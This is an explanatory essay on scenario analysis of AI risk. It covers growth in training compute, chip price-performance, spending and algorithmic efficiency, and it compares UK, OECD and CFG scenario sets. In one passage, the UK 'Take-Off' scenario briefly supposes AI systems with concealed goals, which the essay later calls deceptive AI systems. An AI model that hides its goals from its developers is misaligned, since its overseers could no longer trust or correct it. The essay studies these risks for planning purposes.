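# Scenario analysis of AI risk under uncertain compute growth and algorithmic progress

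## The drivers of AI progress and how uncertain they are

Scenario analysis of AI risk is a way of studying the harm AI might do without first settling how fast it will develop. An analyst picks several growth rates for the inputs that AI progress depends on, called drivers, works out what would follow from each, and reports the results side by side. The main drivers are the money companies spend on computing, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the methods that turn computation into capable systems. All three have grown exponentially for years. Nobody knows how long this growth will last, and even estimates of how fast the methods' efficiency has grown in the past differ by more than a factor of ten.

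In this kind of work, risk means the probability or severity of a stated harm by a stated date. Unlike "AI is dangerous", the statement "An AI system causes a power cut for more than a million people before the end of 2030" specifies a harm and a date, so an analyst can assign it a probability and others can later check whether it happened.

Forecasters usually express such a risk as a single probability, which does not show how much the estimate depends on particular assumptions. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of some AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent (an invented figure). The first expects computing power to keep growing fivefold a year and thinks that safety measures will mostly work. The second expects growth to slow sharply and has little faith in the safety measures. If a shortage of electricity then stops the construction of data centres, the first analyst has to lower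 her estimate substantially, while the second barely has to change his because he already expected a slowdown.

That dependence can be very strong because growth compounds. In an invented example, the computation that goes into the largest AI models grows *c*-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows *a*-fold a year for four years, where *c* is 2, 3 or 5 and *a* is 1.5, 3 or 6, giving nine combinations. In the slowest combination, the product of the two grows threefold a year, or 3⁴ = 81-fold over the four years. In the fastest, it grows thirtyfold a year, or 30⁴ = 810,000-fold. A tenfold difference in annual growth therefore becomes a 10,000-fold difference in total growth.

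### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up. AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8 percent.

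A scenario combines one internally consistent set of values for the drivers with the consequences of those values, without predicting that they will occur. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do a range of tasks that would take people hours, but they need detailed instructions and a good deal of checking. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people across cognitive work. All four scenarios are considered plausible in that analysis, but none is assigned a probability, and there is little consensus among experts on which is most likely.

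Leaving out the probabilities would be strange under ordinary uncertainty. A company that insures houses does not know which ones will burn next year, but it has long records of how many do and an undisputed method for turning those records into a premium, so it can defend a figure averaged over the possible outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. They can still calculate an average, but it depends on weights that other analysts may reasonably reject, and readers cannot see those weights in the final figure. Scenarios avoid the weights, but they show readers only what would happen in each case, not how much to worry about it.

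The drivers of AI progress are uncertain in different ways. Decades of records exist for the price of computation, so the uncertainty is close to what an insurer faces when estimating risk from past claims. Researchers disagree about what to measure to track algorithmic progress.

### Effective compute

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, in many small steps, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Many of the field's measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases of models, chips and data centres. When Epoch AI compiled its summary, the largest known training run was for xAI's model Grok 4, which it estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

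Investment is the spending on those operations, and hardware price-performance is the amount of computation each dollar buys. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine it with the other drivers in a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains with a graph of capability against training compute. Models built with one method form a rising line, and a better method shifts the line to the left because every level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that need a tenth of the compute required two years earlier, the model's effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP relative to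 that earlier year.

Training compute is itself dollars times operations per dollar. So effective compute *E* is the product of spending *S*, compute per dollar *P* and the efficiency gain since the base year *A*, and the yearly growth factors *g* multiply in the same way:

$$E = S \times P \times A, \qquad g_E = g_S \times g_P \times g_A$$

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, used this identity to estimate growth in effective compute. They multiplied annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they rounded down to a tenfold increase per year. They called this figure conservative and placed it at the lower end of published estimates.

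Large products are hard to judge by eye, so analysts often convert growth factors to logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. The base-ten logarithms of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48. They sum to about 1.05, or slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) per year, which comes to 4.2 orders of magnitude over four years. Logarithms also make it easier to compare the drivers, and here algorithms contribute the most, at 0.48 per year.

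Errors compound in the same way, as Genewein and colleagues warn. If the true value of each of their three factors is 1.5 times their estimate, the yearly growth of effective compute is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times their estimate, and the total after four years is about 130 times their estimate. If only the factor for algorithms changes, from 3 to the 6 that they also mention, the yearly product doubles to 22.5 and the four-year total becomes 16 times as large.

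Published growth rates for training compute already include improvements in chips. Multiplying such a rate by a further 1.5 for hardware is a common mistake that counts those improvements twice.

### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the leading models of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, compute has doubled every 5.2 months and grown roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. The 90 percent interval is 4× to 6× a year, which is narrow for this subject.

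The figure is also broadly consistent with older estimates. Epoch's researchers found growth of about 4× a year from 2010 to 2022. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, estimated growth of 4× to 5× a year for each of four groups: notable models in general, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies.

But the interval describes past growth, and the data are thinnest for the most recent period because companies have published little about the training compute of their closed models since early 2025. In a February 2026 article on algorithmic progress, Epoch noted that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If that is right, an analyst who extends the fivefold trend from today may be extending a trend that had already begun to slow.

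One indirect check is the total computing power of the leading developers, which they divide between research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it for OpenAI from the electrical capacity of the company's data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Allowing for better chips, this is equivalent to about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or growth of around 4× a year. A second check is the computing power of the AI chips sold to all buyers each quarter, which grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

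The leading developers' compute has therefore been growing faster than the world's total. That can continue only while others hold chips for them to take over. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

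Bengio and colleagues examine whether physical limits would constrain compute growth earlier. If recent trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and they judge that planned construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. A chip factory takes three to five years to build. Even so, by one estimate they cite, a model could be trained by 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the current trend would require only 10,000 times. They conclude that neither energy nor chips need end the trend before 2030 if investment continues, but they name investment as a major source of uncertainty.

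The same report also shows how much a projection depends on its starting point. One passage gives growth of 125-fold by 2030, and another gives roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend continues. Since 125 is 5³ and 3,000 is close to 5⁵, the gap could come simply from counting three years of fivefold growth in one passage and five years in the other.

Construction plans suggest growth slower than 5× in the near term, at least at a single site. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of about 2.5× in roughly fourteen months. Training compute could still grow faster than this if developers train for longer or across several sites, so these plans are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

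### Spending, and what a dollar buys

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5× a year, and average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2× a year, which is close to the measured growth of training compute, though the periods do not match exactly. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would increase compute by only about 1.5× a year.

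Of the two drivers, analysts know price-performance best. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at about 1.5× a year over six decades. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100 of 2016. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine or ten years, that is between 1.4× and 1.5× a year. The average purchase delivers less performance per dollar than the best chip available, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are high. Progress is also uneven. Average performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. Estimates based on a single year can therefore vary widely, and Epoch has used a longer-run figure of about 30 percent a year.

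Spending is harder to forecast because it depends on decisions that boards of directors have not yet made. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the 2026 capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported a higher total for those four companies, 77 percent above the year before. In July, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026) reported a further increase at Amazon. The industry's spending has therefore been growing about 1.7× or 1.8× a year, about half as fast as the cost of a frontier training run. Capital spending is also an imperfect measure because, as Axios points out, part of it goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing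 systems.

Frontier developers have raised their spending faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast was for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, compared with 3× a year in the previous two years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* has since put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year, in line with Brockman's testimony, and Anthropic's at 4×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

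In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to fund further growth from reserves, lenders or shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic's revenue has been growing unusually fast, and lenders might be less willing to fund a company with slower sales growth.

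Once the leading developers are using all the world's spare chips, growing their compute 4× a year would require total capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which it equates with almost 1 percent of world output. Two years of growth at 2.7× (4 divided by 1.5 to account for better chips) would bring spending to about $7 trillion. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. A scenario with *c* = 5 for four years implicitly assumes that it does.

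### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved as much as about how fast they will improve. The older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024). As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it, the paper covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7× improvement per year, which most people round to 3×, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×.

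The paper measured only pre-training, the first and longest phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, the later phase in which developers refine the model for particular uses, and so missed the reasoning techniques behind much of the recent progress. It also assumed that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction. With updated data, the central figure is still 3×, but the 95 percent interval now runs from 1.5× to 64×.

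*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about 6× a year. Within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the standard kind of test for AI systems, and their scores no longer show which model is more capable. The researchers addressed this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one common scale, where each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The predicted score depends on the difference between *C* and *D*. It is near zero when the benchmark is far too hard for the model, 50 percent when the two are equal, and near 100 percent when the benchmark is far too easy. Fitting this rule to 1,324 scores produced a capability number for every model, so that even models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared.

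They then assumed that capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed only in compute, and they had enough data on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. They used this value to calculate *b* for every model, and among the models at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. With one year's rise in *b*, a developer can reach the same capability while cutting compute by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

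Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The first two Llama families gave *k* = 0.18 and 0.20, with yearly gains of 5× and 4×. Llama 3.1 gave *k* = 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20×. The range across the three families is 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to drop it. The total improvement in capability is known, so when a low *k* implies that compute contributed little, the model attributes more of that improvement to algorithms.

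*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of the well-known estimates. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For a given level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by 16× to 60× a year. The researcher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

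Much of the gap between 3× and 60× exists because the estimates measure different things. They cover different periods and treat post-training differently, but the most consequential difference is whether they measure catch-up, in which a developer repeats what someone else has already done. That developer can learn from the leader's published methods and train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), which lowers the cost of reaching an old capability but not a new one. Ho and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their own data, even though they had removed distilled models. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of those with the highest capability, the rate rose from 6× to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

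An analyst should therefore use the frontier rate for dangers that arise when any system first reaches some level of capability, and the catch-up rate for dangers that arise when thousands of people can afford to train a system that once only a few companies could build. Dangers of the second kind arrive much sooner than a figure of 3× would suggest.

One weakness of the catch-up method is that each line passes through only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that one comparison over a year implies a 5¹²-fold improvement, or 244 million-fold. Epoch AI cites this as an example of the nonsense such fits can produce, and prefers the median of many lines.

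Some researchers have arrived at much lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods experimentally and found that the gain depends on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat its predecessor, the LSTM, by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000×, or 2.23× a year. On this account, much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from an old invention that gives larger gains as companies train bigger models, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing. But this is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short. In the related *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6× a year. Holding the data fixed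 excludes what may be the largest source of improvement, since developers have put enormous effort into cleaner and more useful training data.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed all this evidence in his article for Epoch AI and guessed that efficiency grows about 10× a year with post-training included, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He said the guess could easily change. He also gave a reason to doubt rates this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the second should be about a million times as efficient as the first, which is hard to believe of two fairly similar designs. Still, a simple comparison supports a rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge.

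### Low, central and high rates

The table summarises these measurements as yearly growth factors. The central values are judgements about where the evidence is most concentrated. Another analyst could defend different values, especially for algorithms, where either 3 or 10 would be reasonable.

| Growth per year | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.7× | 2.5× | 3.5× | Recent growth in hyperscalers' capital spending; ten-year investment trend in Genewein and colleagues; training costs in Epoch AI |
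| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× | Longer-run and recent figures from Epoch AI and Epoch AI, with their midpoint |
| Training compute | 2.2× | 3.5× | 5.3× | Product of the two rows above |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.6× | 6× | 50× | Gundlach; central estimate and top of the range in Ho and colleagues |
| Effective compute | 3.5× | 21× | 260× | Product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency |

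The bottom row assumes that the drivers are either all low or all high. Some could be low while others are high, and because the drivers influence one another, the true range could be narrower or wider than these products.

In the invented example, *c* takes the values 2, 3 and 5, which are close to the table's low, central and high rates for training compute. With chips improving 1.5× a year, spending on training grows by a third each year when *c* = 2, doubles when *c* = 3, and more than triples, as it has since 2020, when *c* = 5. The fast case for compute therefore continues the recent trend, and the other two are slowdowns.

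The example's range for algorithmic progress leaves out the high end of the evidence. Its lowest value of *a*, 1.5, is near the bottom of the measured range, and its middle value, 3, is the 2024 historical estimate, but its highest, 6, is only the 2025 central estimate. An analyst who cared about catch-up, or who believed Ho's guess of 10×, would have to add a higher value. The narrower range also reduces the share of the uncertainty that comes from algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about four fifths of the gap between the low and high rates for effective compute in the table, but three fifths in the example.

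## Scenario grids

A scenario grid is a table that lists every combination of assumptions about a few drivers, along with what follows from each. For example, three growth rates for compute and three rates of algorithmic progress make nine combinations. Grids appeal to governments partly because they need little mathematics and no probabilities. The hard parts are choosing which drivers to include and deciding what to do when there are too many combinations to read.

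### The nine combinations

Over the four years of the invented example, the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude is

$$4 \times (\log_{10} c + \log_{10} a)$$

For *c* = 2 and *a* = 1.5 this comes to 4 × (0.30 + 0.18), or 1.9, which is the 81-fold growth of the slowest combination. The full grid is:

| Growth of training compute per year | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
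| *c* = 2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| *c* = 3 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| *c* = 5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Moving from left to right adds 2.4 orders of magnitude in every row, and moving from top to bottom adds 1.6 in every column. Algorithms make the bigger difference only because their range is wider, with the highest rate four times the lowest, compared with two and a half times for compute. If the values of *a* were 2, 3 and 4, compute would make the bigger difference.

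All nine cells include substantial growth. Growth would be zero only if *c* and *a* both equaled 1. If training compute kept growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at the 2× to 6× a year that Bengio and colleagues report, four more years would add between 4.0 and 5.9 orders of magnitude. Only the last two cells of the bottom row therefore continue the trend they measure, and in the other seven at least one driver has slowed.

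Cells with similar totals can represent very different scenarios. Over four years, slow compute growth with fast algorithmic progress (*c* = 2, *a* = 6) gives 4.3 orders of magnitude, and fast compute growth with moderate algorithmic progress (*c* = 5, *a* = 3) gives 4.7. In the slow-compute scenario, the largest training runs grow only 16-fold, but by the end a developer can reach today's best capability with about 1/1,300 of the compute. In the fast-compute scenario, the largest runs grow 625-fold, and reaching today's best capability takes 1/81 of the compute. Many more organisations could therefore afford to copy today's best models in the slow-compute scenario. A freeze on training compute would have a much larger effect in the fast-compute scenario. If algorithms kept improving regardless, the freeze would remove 2.8 of the 4.7 orders of magnitude there, compared with 1.2 of the 4.3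 in the slow-compute scenario.

The table contains no risk figures. To add them, an analyst needs one model that estimates capability from effective compute and another that estimates harm from capability.

### From drivers to scenarios

A driver needs its own axis only if it is both important and uncertain. Hardware price-performance is important, but its low and high estimates differ by only 0.25 orders of magnitude over four years, about a tenth of the range of the algorithms axis. An analyst can fix it at 1.4× with very little effect on the results.

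The analyst then sets levels for each driver. Two levels, usually a plausible low extreme and a plausible high one, give stark contrasts. A third adds a middle case, which readers easily mistake for the forecast. Drivers without a natural numerical measure need a definition for each level that someone could check. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, turned every driver into a yes-or-no question in a set of AI scenarios it worked on from August 2024 to April 2025. For example, "Powerful open-weight models" is a yes if anyone can download the parameters of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Such definitions can be inconsistent even within one project. CFG's list of drivers defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but one of its rules for eliminating combinations describes the same lead as at least one year.

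The number of combinations grows quickly as drivers are added, since *n* drivers at *m* levels each give *m*ⁿ combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses two drivers, AI advancement and the development of talent, to get four scenarios, about the smallest possible grid. The invented example has 3² = 9 cells. A third driver at three levels would make 27, and ten drivers would make 59,049. CFG began with 25 candidate drivers, which would have given more than 33 million combinations if each were a yes-or-no question. It kept nine, which give 512 on the same basis.

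Nobody can write 512 stories, and many of the combinations make no sense. General morphological analysis is a systematic way of discarding those. The analyst lists the possible states of every driver and compares them two at a time, asking whether both could hold in the same world. If they could not, every combination that contains the pair drops out. The number of pairs to judge is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times m^2$$

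which grows much more slowly than *m*ⁿ. Nine yes-or-no drivers give 144 pairs, and a single ruled-out pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. The saving is larger with more levels. Six drivers at five levels give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

CFG used this method, with pairs and a few triplets, and describes four of its exclusions. The first removed worlds in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy but AI has not automated AI research. The second removed worlds without automated research in which alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to share their developers' goals, remains unsolved. The third removed worlds with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead but no international safety agreement. The fourth concerned open-weight models and misuse. Together, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations.

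Only some of these exclusions are based on consistency. CFG dropped the combination of unsolved alignment and non-automated research because it considered the alignment problem less pressing there. It also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, and says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The rule about the arms race rests on a view of how governments behave that other analysts could dispute. A combination's absence from the final set therefore does not mean that it is implausible.

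Elimination also leaves far too many cases. CFG grouped the remaining cases into about ten types by discussing which differences changed the story and which were minor variations. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a period of stalled progress and scarce funding) to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them for diversity as well as plausibility.

### The British government's scenarios

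The UK Government Office for Science has carried out the best-documented exercise of this kind. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) draws on work done in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The office chose five critical uncertainties: AI capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; how widely people use AI; and geopolitics. For each, it defined an axis between two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations of extremes. It then checked each outcome against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

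An updated edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), appeared in June. It has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, because the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use. The five new scenarios follow three trajectories for capability:

| Scenario | AI progress | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use, few job losses, most harms contained |
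| Open Frontier | Slows | Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People still supervise most tasks, allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces much cognitive work, profits go largely abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI systems have concealed goals, rivalry pushes safety aside |

The most useful comparison for studying risk is between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Both score 1 for capability and describe nearly identical AI abilities in 2030. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2, because in Open Frontier many more people have access to capable models and attackers generally outpace defenders. A grid based on compute and algorithmic growth would put both scenarios in the same cell, even though Open Frontier is much more dangerous.

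The office gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, and it leaves out any new action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but it accepts that the law, organisations or public attitudes could hold back the use of very capable systems, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios covers this possibility. The axes also do not deal directly with social effects such as loneliness or inequality. The office adds that compute, data and energy could limit widespread use in many futures, and that public trust may be one of the most important influences on how much people use AI.

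The office used results from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models, as one of several guides to future capability. It also cautions that these results come from structured tasks such as software engineering and do not directly measure messier kinds of work. Its two fastest trajectories are therefore assumptions informed by several kinds of evidence rather than extrapolations of a single trend line.

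### The OECD's four paths

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because the scenarios differ only in the speed of progress, they form a line rather than a grid. The report rates nine abilities in each scenario, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores stay the same. If it accelerates, seven abilities reach 5, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

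As a supplement, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated time horizons at a 50 percent success rate. For software engineering, they started from 137 minutes and doubled the horizon every seven months.

| Path | Assumption about the doublings | Software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
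| Continues | One every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month |

These lengths are greater than they look because the paper appears to use 24-hour days (it counts a month as 43,830 minutes). Twenty-four such days are 576 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour working weeks.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the forecast date depends on it. If each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, AI would reach the level of the accelerating path in 2027. At 3 percent it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. The formula also can't be extended indefinitely, because the waiting times of 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on add up to 70 months, so the time horizon would become infinite in less than six years. The paper avoids this problem by not extrapolating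 beyond a time horizon of one month.

The lowest path on this measure is already out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and puts the software horizon at 4 hours in 2030 if progress stalls. According to the Government Office for Science, the horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. A stall is still possible, but it would now start from a higher level. Scenarios that fix the capability level in a future year go out of date in this way, whereas a grid of growth rates, such as the one for *c* and *a*, needs only a new base year.

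The two sets also cover different ranges. In the British scenarios, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and progress slows only after 2028. A department that tested its plans against only those five scenarios would not consider what happens if AI stops improving next year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a historical analogue for each of the four paths. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after a golden age from the 1940s to the 1960s. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, in line with Moore's law, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. These cases show that technologies can follow each pattern, but one example of each is not enough to estimate how common the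 patterns are.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from the range of paths that governments need contingency plans for several of them. Their agreement with the OECD is not independent confirmation, because Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed and members of his writing team contributed to the OECD's paper.

### What the scenarios leave out

None of the three organisations treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as separate drivers. The Government Office for Science moved further from separating them in 2026, when it shifted constraints such as compute from the ownership and access axis to the capability axis. It had good reason to do so, because a severe chip shortage makes rapid progress unlikely, and keeping constraints and capability on separate axes would create combinations that the office would have to discard. But the capability score no longer shows what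 caused a slowdown.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both receive a score of 1, although progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited compute, poor data for many kinds of work and the limits of current model designs, and developers probably need a new design to get much further. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and compute runs short. Progress might resume within a few years if the conflict ended. A government could prepare for a conflict by securing other sources of chips, but that would help much less if progress depended on a new model design. The narratives explain this difference, but anyone who uses only the scores will miss it.

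The OECD's paths have the same weakness. Progress in the stalling path could stop because larger models no longer bring gains, investors withdraw, the public turns against AI, or a policy decision halts it. CFG deliberately left chip supply and the shortage of training data out of its nine drivers because it regards them as upstream causes that matter mainly through their effect on whether AI comes to automate AI research. That is reasonable for a study of geopolitics, but it omits the driver needed to study how risk varies with compute growth.

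The choice of axes depends heavily on who takes part. CFG gives automated AI research its own axis, while the British exercise includes it under capability. The Government Office for Science moved job losses to a separate axis in 2026, whereas CFG had rejected them as an axis because it considered them a consequence of other drivers. Well-informed people with access to much the same evidence made these different judgements, and neither a vote nor a consistency check can settle them. Morphological analysis cannot add a driver that nobody proposed, because it only removes bad combinations of the drivers already chosen.

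Cutting a grid down to a few stories also makes it harder to isolate the effect of each factor. In the full nine-cell grid, a reader can hold algorithms fixed and see what compute does, which the five British scenarios do not allow. Take-Off has the fastest progress, but it also has deceptive AI systems and an arms race, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger comes from speed. Even if the effects of the six axes simply added up, an analyst would need at least seven scenarios to separate them (one for the starting level and one for each axis).

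Leaving out probabilities does not stop readers from supplying them. Someone who sees five scenarios may well give each a 20 percent chance. For the British set, this would mean a 40 percent chance that progress slows, 40 percent that it continues and 20 percent that it accelerates, only because the office wrote two scenarios for each of the slower trajectories and one for the fastest. Equal weights on the OECD's four paths would put half the probability on the two extremes. But when Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected, the answers matched the two middle paths, although all of the experts considered a wide range plausible.

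The same error is easy to make with a numerical grid. Four of the nine cells in the example show growth of more than 10,000-fold, so a reader who counts cells would put the chance of such growth at 44 percent. If the analyst adds a fourth column for *a* = 10, all three new cells exceed 10,000-fold, and the share rises to seven of twelve, or 58 percent. The apparent chance has risen by 14 percentage points without any new evidence about AI.

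### Testing plans

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are for testing policies, not for predicting. The Government Office for Science asks officials to work out what each scenario would mean for their own field. Suppose a government plans to control dangerous uses of AI by supervising the three or four companies that train the largest models. The plan might work in Take-Off, where the United States controls access to the leading systems. It fails in Open Frontier, where many companies compete and anyone can download a model almost as good as the best. Officials learn from that failure even if they consider Open Frontier unlikely.

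This is a good but limited defence of the method. Planners can find a plan's weaknesses largely without probabilities, but how much they should spend on fixing them depends heavily on how likely the scenarios are. This is a problem for methods that compare policies across many scenarios. The test is also limited by the choice of scenarios. A plan that passes all five British scenarios has not been tested against an early stall, or against very capable AI that few people use.

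RAND, an American research organisation, takes a similar view in its April 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The review defines artificial general intelligence mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved earlier but remain far apart. Markets and compute-based models centre on the 2030s, while a large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, but much of it persists among people who use the same definition and data.

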